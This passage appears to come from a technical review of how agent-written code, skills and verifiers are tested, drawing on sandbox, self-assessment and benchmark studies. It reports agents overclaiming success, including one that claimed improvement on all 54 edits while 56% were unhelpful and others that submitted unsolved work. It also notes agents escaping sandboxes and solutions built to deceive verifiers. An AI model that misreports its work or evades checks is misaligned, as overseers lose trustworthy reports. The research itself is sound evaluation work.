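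*A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on simulated robot tasks. In one experiment, an agent first developed its program using exact object positions from the simulator. It then had to make the program work from colour and depth images, as a real robot must. A comparison agent used images throughout. The agents ran Claude Opus 5 for the first three tasks in the table and Claude Fable 5.1 for the other four. Success rates are averages over three runs, on layouts the agents had not trained on.

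| Task | Exact positions first, then images | Images throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Hanging a tool | 16% | 63% |
| Meshing gears | 33% | 40% |
| Inserting a USB-C plug | 31% | 16% |
| Kitchen task | 33% | 62% |
| Coffee task | 76% | 64% |
| Threading | 86% | 2% |
| Putting away a mug | 93% | 77% |

Starting with exact positions helped in four tasks and hurt in three. The average was 52% with this start and 46% without it, but only because of the threading task. Excluding threading, the averages were 47% with it and 54% without. The starting program can evidently be very useful or quite harmful, and seven tasks with three runs each are too few to show which is more common.

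The kitchen task shows how the harm can arise. The agent developed a grasp while the simulator supplied exact positions, so the program had no need to check their precision. But the grasp needed more precise positions than the images could provide. Chen and colleagues found that programs developed with exact positions usually contained fewer checks and recovery steps. After the change to images, agents tended to patch the old structure instead of reorganising it.

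Chen and colleagues also tested ten agent settings with a library that included task-specific skills written by experts. New code made up 12% to 24% of the first programs written by Claude Opus 5 at its highest effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. After two rounds of feedback, these models succeeded in 64% to 77% of trials. Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra wrote only 4% to 7% new code and succeeded in 44% to 48% of trials after feedback. Chen and colleagues conclude that weaker models stay within the library while stronger ones build on it. The comparison can't show that writing new code caused the higher success rates, because the models differ in many other ways.

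### Controllers that kept working when the physics changed

Some stored programs still work without edits after large changes to their environment. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) had a language model write policies for games, including Flappy Bird, in which the player makes a falling bird flap to pass through gaps between pipes. They took the best program from each of three runs and made eight changes to the game, including to its gravity, drag, flap strength, pipe speed and gap width.

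All three programs survived the full 20,000-step test under four of the changes: stronger gravity, drag that depended on speed, an increase in gravity partway through the game, and a narrower gap. When a program failed under a change, Ahmed and colleagues kept its structure and refitted only its numerical constants by playing the changed game. This restored full survival in three of the five failing cases and improved the other two.

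Feedback probably explains this robustness. A rule such as "flap when the bird is below the middle of the gap" checks the bird's position at every step. If gravity becomes stronger, the bird drops below the middle sooner and the program flaps more often, with no change to the code. A program that stored a fixed sequence of flap times would fail at once. Code can therefore generalise well beyond the runs it was written from when it measures the quantity that matters and keeps correcting its actions.

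The successful refits also suggest a way to distinguish hidden preconditions in a program's constants from those in its structure. A constant such as the height at which to flap may suit only one strength of gravity, but more play can correct it without rewriting the program. The structure of the flapping rule assumes that the bird comes down when it stops flapping, which is false under reversed gravity. Ahmed and colleagues report that no choice of constants restored successful play in that case, so the program itself had to change.

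Flappy Bird is an easy test. The program received the positions, sizes and speeds of all objects in the same format before and after each change, so it did not have to handle renamed buttons on a website or imprecise positions from a camera image. It also ran alone, so no earlier skill could leave the game in an unexpected state.

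## Running the code in a sandbox before accepting it

Ahmed and colleagues tested their Flappy Bird programs by changing the game and running them again. Many agent systems also run new code before storing it, though usually in the environment where the agent has just been working. Running the code catches faults that are easy to miss when reading it, such as an infinite loop. Whether it catches a hidden precondition depends on the state the run starts from and how the system judges the result.

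### From a fresh environment to a verdict

A careful execution check of the clinic's function would have seven steps:

1. Build a fresh environment. The system starts a new container, an isolated set of files and programs, with a fixed version of Python and a fixed list of packages.
2. Restore a known state. It copies in the log for one past day and deletes any report left by an earlier run.
3. Set limits. The run may take ten seconds and 500 megabytes of memory, and it may not use the network.
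4. Run the code.
5. Record the trace, which includes the result, any error messages, the files that changed and the time taken.
6. Compare the outcome with a criterion. Here, the average must match the figure the agent sent on that day.
7. Accept the function into the library, or reject it and give the model the trace.

The first two steps prevent false successes. If the criterion is that a report exists at the end, and an earlier run left one in the folder, a function that does nothing will pass. A project may also run only because an earlier one installed a package it needed. To prevent this, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, returned the machine to exactly 91 packages after testing each of 300 projects written by agents.

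The sandbox's limits must be tested too, because agents have sometimes acted outside their sandboxes. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran probes before each agent started. Some tried forbidden operations, some tried to get around the restrictions, and others checked that permitted operations still worked. If a required probe failed, the system discarded the sandbox and started a new one.

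Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, limits the verdict from a run to the version of the code, the version of the verifier and the environment used in that run. A corrected program counts as a new candidate and needs its own run.

### What different criteria show

Systems differ most in their criterion for accepting code. The table lists four criteria, roughly from weakest to strongest, and gives an example of a fault in the clinic's code that each would let through.

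| Criterion | What a pass shows | Fault that could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| No crash | The code finished on this input | The function returns 0 for an empty log |
| Some change of state | The code had an effect | The function saves a report with the waits in the wrong unit |
| Task completed | The result was right from one starting state | The function crashes on an empty log |
| Task completed from several starting states | The result was right from each of those states | The function crashes on an entry that none of those logs contained |

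In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) used the weakest criterion as a first filter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote policies for games in which ten agents share a small world. In one game, Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents spend effort clearing waste from a river. A parser rejected code with dangerous operations, such as file or network access, and each remaining policy then had to run for 50 steps without crashing. The model had up to three attempts to pass these checks.

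A full game lasts 1,000 steps, so the filter covered only the first 5%. More importantly, a policy can run without errors and still play badly. Claude's first policies for Cleanup averaged a total reward of −1.01 per step, while a team that stood still would have scored 0. Gallego then scored each policy on five random versions of the game and gave the model the results. After three rounds, Claude's policies averaged between 1.14 and 1.37, depending on how detailed the feedback was.

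Coding agents also finish tasks without solving them. Jarmak reports 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work every time but, as measured by an external check, solved only 44% of its tasks.

The strongest criterion in the table, used for example in AutoHarness's test rollouts, still depends on which starting states the system tries. A few runs can easily miss a rare starting state.

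### How Agent Skill Induction tests a new function

It is hard to make a run test the new code and not the agent that calls it. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, April 2025) presents one of the more careful solutions, called Agent Skill Induction. They tried it on the 812 tasks of WebArena, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to attempt the tasks, judge the attempts and write the functions.

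After each attempt, the model judges whether the agent solved the task. If it did, the system removes any steps that caused errors, shortens the agent's notes, and then asks the model to write reusable functions. Removing the failed steps makes the record easier to use, but it also removes evidence of when an action fails.

In one example, the agent clicked "Marketing" and "All Reviews", typed "satisfied" into a search box, clicked "Search" and sent the user the answer, 2. The model turned the first two clicks into a function called `open_marketing_reviews`, and the typing and the last click into another called `search_reviews`.

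The simplest test would be to give the agent the same task again with the new functions available. Wang and colleagues found that the agent did not always use them, in which case its success says nothing about the functions. They therefore have the model rewrite the record so that it calls the functions wherever possible. In simplified form, the example becomes:

```python
open_marketing_reviews()
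search_reviews('satisfied')
send_msg_to_user('2')
```

The last line of this version sends the right answer even if both functions do nothing, so the system cuts every ordinary action after the last function call. It runs the remaining code, here the first two lines, and then lets the agent finish the task within the usual number of steps. To answer correctly, the agent has to get the number from the website again.

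The system accepts the functions if the whole run passes three tests:

- The judge decides that the agent solved the task.
- The run contains a call to at least one of the new functions.
- Every call to a function changes the state of the website or browser.

A function enters the library only if the run called it. The second and third tests catch cases where the agent succeeds without the new function or the function has no effect. But the agent takes over after the last call, so if a function opens the wrong page and the agent then finds the right one itself, all three tests can still pass.

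### What the check was worth

Programs passed these tests in 15.6% of turns. Wang and colleagues compared Agent Skill Induction with Agent Workflow Memory, which stores procedures as text without running them and added skills in 31.4% of turns. The two methods learned from similar numbers of attempts judged successful, 58 and 70. Although Agent Skill Induction accepted skills about half as often, its agent solved 40.4% of the WebArena tasks, compared with 36.3% with the unverified text and 32.7% with no skills.

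Some of this advantage comes from being able to call a skill as a function instead of reading it as advice. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues tried four combinations on WebArena's shopping site:

| Skills | How the agent uses them | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified text | Reads them | 32.6% |
| Verified programs | Reads them | 36.4% |
| Verified programs rewritten as text | Reads them | 39.0% |
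| Verified programs | Calls them | 40.1% |

The paper reports that verification improved success by 4.2 points, citing the step from the first row to the second, but those figures differ by 3.8. The first row's 32.6% also doesn't match the main results, where the agent with unverified text solved 34.8% of the shopping tasks and the agent with no skills solved 32.6%. The verified skills rewritten as text are 4.2 points better than the 34.8% result, which may be where the reported number comes from. Depending on the rows and baseline used, verified skills that the agent only reads improve success by 1.6 to 6.4 points.

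None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the check, because the verified skills began as programs and the unverified ones as text. Wang and colleagues found that the text skills often had redundant steps and details specific to one task. Writing a function may force a model to separate the general procedure from the example, even if nobody runs the function. A cleaner experiment would compare a library of all the programs with a library of only the accepted ones.

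### A second run from the same state

Agent Skill Induction tests a function on the task the agent has just solved, on the same website. The function `open_marketing_reviews` needs links named "Marketing" and "All Reviews", and a starting page that shows the "Marketing" link. These conditions held when the agent first did the task, so they hold again in the test. The test can catch a function that fails to reproduce the original steps, but it gives little information about whether the function would work under other conditions.

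The same model also judges both runs, so if it misreads the task and counts reviews that contain "unsatisfied", it may well accept the same wrong answer twice. WebArena has a program that scores each task, but Wang and colleagues used it only to measure the final results, since an agent in ordinary use would not have such a program.

They did test the stored functions elsewhere afterwards, with ten information-seeking tasks on each of three real websites similar to the simulated ones:

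| Website | No skills | Text skills | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 80.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Reddit | 40.0% | 56.7% | 76.7% |
| Google Maps | 63.3% | 100% | 93.3% |

A function for searching products worked on Target without changes, but one for sorting them did not, because it picked an option from a drop-down menu and Target opens a sidebar instead. The admission check could not have revealed this, since the menu was there every time the check ran.

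The failure did little damage because the agent usually noticed that the sorting function didn't fit the page and seldom tried to use it. In effect, the agent checked the precondition before each call. Another stored program would have called the sorting function without this check. Letting the agent update its functions on the new sites slightly reduced the number of steps but didn't change the success rates, though small improvements would be hard to detect with only ten tasks per site.

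### Self-assessment against an outside measurement

A model that judges its own work has a conflict of interest. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) measured how much this matters. An agent repeatedly edited a website's signup pages to increase signups. A simulator estimated the number of signups from page size, text length, the number of steps and whether the page had a clear signup button. The simulator ran on a separate network that the agent couldn't access.

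Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change. In the first, the system accepted the agent's claim. In the second, a stronger model decided after reading the files, the edits and its own earlier verdicts. In the third, the system kept a change only if the simulator showed more signups. Each method had three runs of six changes, making 54 changes across the three methods. Signups averaged 33.3 at the start.

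| Who decided | Unhelpful changes accepted | Improvements rejected | Highest signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 100% | 0% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 40% | 37.5% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 0% | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement all 54 times, but 56% of the changes had no effect or reduced signups. Its first changes usually helped, because the original pages had obvious faults. Later it added plausible touches such as customer testimonials, which made the page heavier and reduced signups. Nothing stopped it from undoing its earlier progress.

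The stronger model was more critical, but 44% of the changes it accepted were still harmful. For example, it approved a new header with a list of benefits, and signups then fell by 23. The simulator has two zeros because its rule was to accept exactly the changes that raised its own count.

On a second task, success depended on five visible requirements, such as having exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The same stronger model accepted no unhelpful changes on this task. It could evidently check requirements it could see, but on the first task it lacked the information it needed. The agent's own verdict was useless on both tasks.

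A model that reviews a stored function can read which button the function clicks, but it often can't tell from the code whether the website still has that button. Running the function on the site shows this, provided that the verifier measures the result itself and doesn't rely on the agent's account of it.

The experiment is a small pilot with one agent model and simulated users, and it tested edits to web pages, not stored code. The exact rates depend on how the simulator weighs each feature. An outside measurement can also be wrong. For example, the simulator counted an improvement when the agent removed the email confirmation step. The stronger model had rejected such a change because it would only add unverified signups, and that was arguably the better decision.

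An evaluation also loses independence when it scores a program on the same tasks used to choose the best version. The chosen version has usually had some luck on those tasks, so its score on them is too high. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) examined 90 studies of self-improving systems and found that 54 reported results independent of the selection, while 14 others had used the evaluation tasks to select a version.

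### Admission checks across skill libraries

*Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers published up to the end of May 2026, concluded that admission checks and repair are repeatedly important. It also found that the verifier's quality makes a material difference when a system trains a model together with its skills.

Li grades the evidence for such patterns from A to D. An A requires either several controlled ablations, which are experiments that remove one component and keep the rest, or one clean ablation with independent support. A B requires one controlled study or a strong measurement from a benchmark or real use. A C means benchmark results agree but no clean ablation shows the cause, and a D means only the design of existing systems supports the claim. By this standard, the shopping-site comparison in Agent Skill Induction is not a clean ablation. Li also avoids ranking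 systems across papers, since the model, tools and evaluator often differ as well.

The survey lists the checks available to 35 representative methods. Eight store executable code, and six of those use unit tests, trial runs or rewards from the environment. The other 27 mostly store text, records of past runs or changes to the model itself. Seven of these have only an indirect check, and two have none. The categories are broad, and Li lists Voyager under unit tests although a GPT-4 instance gave Voyager's verdicts after assessing a single run.

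### Conditions that the sandbox supplies

A sandbox has its own packages, permissions, network access and data, and code can rely on any of them. For instance, if the clinic's sandbox contains only finished logs, no test run there can reveal that the function sometimes reads the log before it is finished.

Davidovich and colleagues measured how permissions and network access affect agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Agents normally work as root, the account with full control of the machine, and can download anything. The study's strictest policy gave them an ordinary account, let them write to only a few folders and limited their network access to 205 approved internet domains and the service running their model. Many companies impose similar restrictions.

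Each task comes with a reference solution that works in the normal sandbox. Under the strict policy, only 50 of the 89 solutions worked. Davidovich and colleagues rewrote another 32 to comply, and the last seven tasks required something the policy forbids. Most of the broken solutions installed software for the whole machine or downloaded files from a blocked site. One failed because Git, a program that tracks changes to files, needed the user's name in a settings file that belonged to root.

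The study also tested twelve combinations of model and agent software with and without the restrictions. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Under the restrictions, average success fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 tasks with rewritten solutions, and from 73.8% to 71.8% on the 50 tasks whose solutions still worked.

Stored code is more like a reference solution than an agent, because it fails if a folder it needs is locked. An agent can look for another folder, and many did, though this took more time and tokens. The share of reference solutions that broke, 39 of 89, is therefore a better measure of the risk for skill libraries than the drop in the agents' success. It probably overstates the risk for a small function like the clinic's, though, because many of these tasks involve installing and configuring software.

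Code can depend on settings that exist only inside its own script. In one task, the agents had to install a statistical package and use it to estimate values. Under the strict policy, the estimates passed their checks in 34 of 36 runs. But each agent had set the package's location only inside its own script, so every check that opened a new session failed. A call from a second program exposed this fault, which rerunning the script in the same place would have missed.

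Verifiers also depend on the environment they run in. Davidovich and colleagues found five that rejected valid work because they looked for a program only where the root user would normally install it. One task asked for a version of the database program SQLite. Under the strict policy, the original verifier rejected every attempt, but it accepted 80.6% of them when it also checked the folder named in the task.

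Rebuilding a project on a clean machine is a direct way to find missing packages. Vangala and colleagues asked Claude Code, Codex and Gemini for 100 projects each and told them to include everything needed to run the code elsewhere. Only 205 of the 300 projects ran as delivered. The success rate was 89.2% for Python, 61.9% for JavaScript and 44.0% for Java. The models date from 2025, so current agents may do better.

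Most of the 95 project failures had little to do with the environment. Fifty projects contained ordinary bugs, 10 had left out a package and 4 conflicted with the system. This is a good reason to run code before accepting it, but weak evidence that code often depends on the original machine.

A test on a clean machine can also miss an unlisted package. One machine-learning project listed three packages but also used NumPy, which it didn't list. The rebuilt project still ran because the listed packages install NumPy for their own use.

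Testing the code with the account, packages and network rules it will have in use removes many of these differences, but those settings change over time. Davidovich and colleagues could predict which tasks the new policy would hurt most by replaying the reference solutions under it before any agent ran. A skill library could likewise rerun every stored function under new permissions or package versions before they take effect, to find out which functions break.

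## Tests for the cases no rollout reached

Rerunning stored functions under new settings reuses the inputs of earlier runs, so the waiting-time function is never tested on an empty log. A tester has to make up that input and decide what the correct result would be. A mistake in either step can lead the tester to accept faulty code or reject correct code.

### Unit tests written by a model

The most direct method is to ask a language model for unusual inputs and their correct results. For the waiting-time function, these inputs might include an empty log, a log with one row and a row with a negative wait. The model's training data includes such cases from other programs, so its suggestions aren't limited to what the agent has seen. But its expected results can be wrong. If the prompt includes the repaired function, the model may write a test that expects 0 for an empty log only because the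 function returns 0.

In *OPENSKILL*, Yan, Song and colleagues (2026) take the expected results from outside sources instead. Their agent searches documentation, code repositories and web pages before writing a skill. A separate session of the model then writes tests from facts such as the number of rows in a public dataset or the documented output format of a function. The agent revises the skill for up to three rounds. For the clinic, the manual of the logging software might give the unit of the waiting times, and a test based on it would expose a function that treats seconds as minutes.

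With Claude Opus 4.6, agents using these skills averaged 43.6% on SkillsBench, compared with 34.7% for the best automated alternative and 44.5% for skills written by people. With GPT-5.2, the averages were 42.1%, 33.3% and 44.8%. Yan and colleagues report that their tests covered 88.9% of the intentions behind the benchmark's hidden tests. The automated alternatives had neither the outside information nor the tests, so the comparison doesn't show how much the tests contributed. Because the system built its skills separately for each task, the results are weak evidence about whether the skills would work on other tasks.

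A model's test may also fail to trigger the fault it targets. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, check for this by running each test on the project with and without the patch. If the test passes both times, the patch gets no credit. Their agent, based on the small model Qwen3-Coder-30B, used this check to guide a search over up to eight combinations of repair location and approach. It solved 264 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while a control that made eight ordinary attempts solved 234 and took more than twice as many steps. Without the run on the unpatched project, the agent solved 237.

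The two runs show that the patch changed the behaviour the test measures, but the new behaviour can still be wrong. The clinic's repair would pass this check because a test that only detects crashes fails before the repair and passes after it.

### Properties and related inputs

Property-based testing checks code against a statement that must hold for every valid input, rather than against individual answers. A tool generates hundreds of random inputs and, when the statement fails for one, looks for a simpler input that also makes it fail. For the waiting-time function, the statement could be that the average lies between the shortest and the longest wait.

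The generator can produce rare cases more often than they occur in ordinary use. If it gives each log between 0 and 9 rows with equal probability, a tenth of the logs are empty, and the chance that none of 100 logs is empty is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. But the person or model that writes the generator has to think to include zero rows. A generator that always makes at least one row repeats the assumption that caused the fault. The property can also be too weak. For example, a function that returned the median wait would satisfy it on every log with at least one row.

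Metamorphic testing compares the results for two related inputs, so the tester needn't know the right answer for either. Shuffling the rows of a log must leave the average wait unchanged, and doubling every wait must double the average. The repaired function meets both conditions on an empty log because it returns 0 each time. But it fails a third condition, that adding five minutes to every wait must raise the average by five minutes, because it still returns 0. This failure shows that the 0 doesn't behave like an average, but not what the function should return instead. Shuffling the bins would also have exposed the order dependence in FunSearch's bin-packing function.

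### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how good a set of tests is. A tool makes many small changes to a program, each meant to introduce a fault, and runs the tests on every changed version, or mutant. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. The mutation score is

killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

An equivalent mutant behaves like the original on every input, so no test can kill it.

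Suppose the repaired waiting-time function has two tests. Waits of 10, 20 and 60 minutes must give 30, and an empty log must not cause a crash.

| Mutant | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Multiplies by the number of rows instead of dividing | Killed, because it returns 270 instead of 30 |
| Lacks the branch for an empty log | Killed, because it crashes |
| Returns 1 for an empty log | Survives |
| Returns 0 for a log with one row too | Survives |
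| Checks for a length of at most 0 instead of exactly 0 | Equivalent, because no length is negative |

The score is 2 / (5 − 1), or 50%. The surviving mutants show that no test uses a log with a single row and none checks the value returned for an empty log. A careless tester could fill the second gap with a test that requires 0, the function's current output. Adding a one-row test as well would raise the score to 100%, but the tests would now require the workaround's output. Mutation testing finds gaps in the tests, but it uses the program's current behaviour as its reference.

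Mohsin and colleagues used mutants to train a model to write better tests. For each training task, the model wrote a patch and a test for it. Fixed rules and a separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, then produced faulty variants of the patch. The system discarded variants that passed the benchmark's own tests, since these might behave the same as the patch, and rewarded the model according to the share of the remaining variants that its test detected. A variant counted as detected only if it failed an assertion, a line that specifies what the result must be, and not if it crashed.

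On 270 tasks kept out of training, this raised the share solved at the first attempt from 35.2% to 43.0%. The same training without mutants reached only 38.1%. With mutants, the share of wrong patches that the tests accepted fell from 27.0% to 12.6%, and the median number of assertions per test rose from zero to eleven. The researchers had analysed all 270 tasks while developing the method, so they weren't entirely new, but the success rate also rose on two other benchmarks.

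Mutants only partly resemble real mistakes. The trained model's tests rejected 91% of mutants of familiar kinds but only 74% of wrong patches written by independent systems, so the false acceptance rate for such patches is 26%, about twice the main figure.

Even a low rate of false acceptance can leave many wrong patches among the accepted ones. The trained model's tests accepted 80% of correct patches and 12.6% of wrong ones, yet only 41.7% of the patches they accepted were correct. These figures are consistent with about one patch in ten being correct. Of 1,000 patches, the tests would then accept 80 of the 100 correct ones and about 113 of the 900 wrong ones. An admission check therefore protects a library best when the model already writes mostly correct code.

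### Environments written to defeat a policy

For a policy, an unusual input is a whole environment, such as a maze with a locked door. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.2 to write both policies and environments, with opposite goals. In each round, the model writes several policies for the newest environment, and the system keeps the best one. The model then writes several new environments, and the system keeps the one where existing policies succeed least often. For the clinic, a second model would write programs that generate logs and keep the program that made the function fail most often, perhaps one whose logs contain many closed days.

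A policy adapted to the newest environment can get worse in earlier ones, just as a repair can break a case that used to work. The system therefore keeps all the policies and tests each of them in every environment. It then chooses the probabilities p for drawing one policy at the start of each run, so that the success rate in the worst environment is as high as possible:

maximise over p: the minimum over environments j of Σᵢ pᵢ mᵢⱼ

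where mᵢⱼ is the success rate of policy i in environment j. Suppose policy A succeeds 90% of the time in one environment and 20% in another, and policy B succeeds 30% and 80% of the time. Using A in 5 of 12 runs and B in the other 7 gives 55% in both environments, whereas either policy alone would drop to 30% or less in one of them.

The table shows success rates in environments that neither side had written. Each maze figure covers three standard mazes, and the driving test used a simulated town the policies had never driven in.

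| Test | Newest policy | Equal mixture of all policies | Computed mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 100% | 62–86% | 100% |
| Driving | 62% | 13% | 71% |

These are averages over only two runs of the method. The newest policies had also developed against hostile environments, so the nine-point difference in driving measures the value of the mixture. The table has no policies that developed in random environments, so it doesn't show how much the hostile ones helped. Sygkounas and colleagues did find that GPT-5.2 failed when it had to write a policy for the hardest environment without the easier ones before it.

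An opponent that may write anything can also win unfairly, for instance by building a maze with no route to the exit. COvolve prevents this with ready-made functions that keep every environment solvable. An opponent for the clinic's function would need a similar rule about what counts as a valid log. Otherwise it could win by filling the log with random characters.

### Blind spots that code and tests share

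A tester is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the programmer. The probability that a fault escapes is

P(the code mishandles the case) × P(the tester misses it, given that the code mishandles it)

If the code mishandles a case 10% of the time and an independent tester misses it 10% of the time, the fault escapes 1% of the time. If the tester instead misses 80% of the cases that the code mishandles, the fault escapes 8% of the time. This is a danger when one model writes both the code and the tests, since it may overlook the same case in both.

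Mohsin and colleagues measured how well a model's tests pick out its own correct patches. The untrained model wrote eight patches per task, and at least one was correct for 46.7% of the tasks. Picking a patch at random would have solved 26.0% of the tasks, and picking with the model's own tests solved 33.5%, so the tests achieved about 36% of the possible improvement over random choice. After all the training, that share was about 59%. A model's tests evidently can catch some of its own mistakes, but these figures don't separate blind spots shared by the patches and tests from weak tests.

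Another of their experiments comes closer to separating them. It combined patches from the untrained or the trained model with tests from either one:

| Patches from | Tests from | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | Untrained model | 31.9% |
| Untrained model | Trained model | 36.5% |
| Trained model | Untrained model | 38.5% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 43.0% |

If each model's tests were especially likely to miss its own mistakes, the two matched pairs should do worse than the two mixed ones. The two averages are practically equal, at 37.45% and 37.5%. However, the trained model started as the untrained one, so tests from both may miss the same mistakes. Tests from an unrelated model would make a much better comparison.

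### A self-review that rarely changed the code

A cheaper remedy is to tell the model to look for its own blind spots. Mohsin and colleagues tried this with the untrained model and a long prompt, which appeared after the agent had submitted a patch. It told the agent to assume that the patch was wrong and to work through five steps:

1. Restate the issue and derive the correct result from it before looking at what the patch produces.
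2. Check that each edit removes the cause. The prompt names swallowed exceptions, values forced into range and special treatment of the reported input as repairs to reject.
3. Write a separate script that compares the code with the result from step 1, and run the project's tests.
4. Try empty, missing, zero, negative, malformed, duplicate and out-of-order inputs, and decide the right behaviour for each from the issue.
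5. Remove leftovers and confirm that no existing test has become weaker.

These instructions address nearly every fault in the clinic's repair. An agent that followed them would have tested the code on an empty log and asked what the average wait should be when the log has no entries.

The agent could go through the review up to three times per patch. It solved 184 of the 500 tasks, compared with 189 for a single attempt without review, and took 4.6 times as many steps. Between 78% and 85% of the reviews changed no code. A difference of five tasks is too small to show that the review did harm, but the review clearly didn't improve results enough to justify the extra steps. One likely reason is that a model that misreads an issue will misread it again when restating it. The model was also small, and larger ones may follow such a prompt better.

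The agent in the two-run experiment described earlier solved 80 more tasks than the agent with the review, using the same model. It also tried several repairs, so the check accounts for only part of the difference. Still, it got new information from running the code, while most of the reviews left the agent's first opinion unchanged.

### Verifiers that reject correct work

Tests designed to catch every mistake may also reject good code. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write verifiers for 222 tasks, including tool calls, changes to a simulated shop or bank, and software patches. Each model saw the task but not the cases later used to test its verifier. The 4,993 cases consisted of 1,566 valid solutions and 3,427 invalid ones, and some of the invalid ones were deliberate attempts to deceive a verifier.

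The models' verifiers rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of the valid ones. The benchmark's main score is the sum of the two rates minus 100, so a verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 0. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 62.1, accepting 67.4% of valid solutions and rejecting 94.6% of invalid ones.

A high rejection rate can therefore be misleading. On the tasks that change a simulated environment, GPT-5.6 Sol's verifiers accepted none of the attempted deceptions but only 23.0% of the valid solutions. In detailed records for nine models, verifiers that rejected every solution to their task caused 88% to 96% of all false rejections.

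Many of the valid solutions were metamorphic tests of the verifiers, because they changed something that should not affect the verdict. GPT-6 Astra's verifiers accepted 69% of the reference solutions and 68% of versions with cosmetic changes, but only 57% of solutions that reached the goal by a different method. Part of the drop for different methods may come from the mix of tasks, since some tasks had more alternative solutions than others.

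The clinic's admission check could easily make such a mistake if it compares results as text. Python prints the function's answer as "30.0", which doesn't match the expected "30", so the check would reject it.

The verifiers in established benchmarks have faults too. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks and removed 45 because of errors in the original materials. They removed all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, 35 of them because the program that reads the test results counted skipped tests as passed. They also removed three tasks from SWE-bench Verified because a patch that changed nothing could pass. These faults mostly cause false acceptances, the opposite of the usual error in the models' verifiers.

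### A file name that ruled out the right repair

One of GPT-6 Astra's verifiers shows how self-testing can miss a false rejection. In a task to fix a fault in Django's database queries, the verifier rejected any patch that changed an `__init__.py` file or certain test files. The task contained no such restriction, and Django keeps ordinary program code in `__init__.py` files.

Before submitting the verifier, the model tested it with a correct patch, a wrong patch and an empty one. After some technical repairs, the verifier judged all three correctly. But the correct patch changed a different file, `query.py`, so the test didn't exercise the restriction. In the hidden cases, the verifier rejected all four correct patches, each of which changed an `__init__.py` file. These patches were superficial variations of a single repair, so the four rejections count as one mistake.

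The same model, running in Claude Code, wrote another verifier for this task that protected the test files without banning the file name. It accepted all four correct patches and rejected all ten wrong ones, so the ban had added no protection, at least in this case.

Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty verifiers in this way. Eight had passed self-tests that used only solutions their unjustified rules allowed. The model submitted the other eight before they had accepted any complete solution. One verifier used a word list to count the office items in an order. The list lacked "headphones", so the verifier found two items instead of three and rejected all nine valid solutions.

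For both problems, Yin and colleagues recommend simple checks. A tester confirms that at least one complete valid solution passes, then varies whatever the task leaves open, such as the file that a patch changes. They did not test whether these checks help. More reasoning effort was not enough, since it raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 0.5 points in one agent program and lowered it by 1.3 in the other.

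### A verifier with a hidden precondition

A verifier is a program, so it can have hidden preconditions too. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, had agents write verifiers for 33 desktop applications. Each verifier reads its application's files and databases directly. One task in the photo program darktable was to import three images, rate them and give each the tag "batch_processed". The agent did everything correctly, but the verifier failed it on four of ten criteria.

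All four concerned the tag. The verifier looked for tag names in a database called `library.db`, but the installed version of darktable keeps them in `data.db`. The query failed with a missing-table error, which the verifier counted as a failed criterion. A better verifier would have reported that it could not check the tags, which would have pointed to a fault in the verifier rather than the agent.

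Wei and colleagues found this by comparing the verifier's verdict with that of a language model that was given the agent's actions and screenshots. The two disagreed on 159 of 450 trial tasks, and the verifier was wrong in 76 of those cases. An automatic repair loop fixed 68 of the 76. On a separate set of 120 tasks, agreement between the verifiers and human judges rose from 85.2% to 94.1%.

The language model matched the human verdict on 95 of the 120 tasks, whereas the repaired verifiers matched it on 113. The model could still help correct the verifiers because it made different mistakes. However, the method misses errors that both make, because it examines only disagreements. Changing a verifier to agree with the model when the model is wrong would also make the verifier worse, which is why the comparison with people matters.

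### How a strict test can favour narrow code

False rejections may look harmless, since they only keep code out of the library. But in a repair loop they change which code gets in. In the simple model of that loop, with probabilities c for a correct repair and w for a workaround that passes, suppose the check also rejects a share r of the correct repairs. The loop then ends in a workaround with probability

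w / (c(1 − r) + w)

For the easy fault with c = 0.6 and w = 0.1, rejecting 90% of the correct repairs raises the share of accepted repairs that are wrong from 14% to about 63%, even though the model writes the same repairs.

A function that returns "no data" for an empty log fails the test that requires 0. The loop reports the failure to the model, and the model puts the 0 back. The SWE-bench Verified tests that depend on details of the developers' own patch can have the same effect.

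The verifiers to worry about accept some correct solutions and reject others. A verifier that rejects everything doesn't distort the choice in this way, because it accepts no workarounds either, and the missing output soon becomes obvious. In one set of 222 verifiers by GPT-6 Astra, 123 accepted every valid solution to their task, 76 accepted none and 23 accepted some. A verifier by Qwen3.7 Plus also accepted only some. Its task allowed programs to leave out an argument with a default value, but it rejected the four valid solutions that did so and accepted the five that included it. An agent that learned from these results would conclude that the argument is required.

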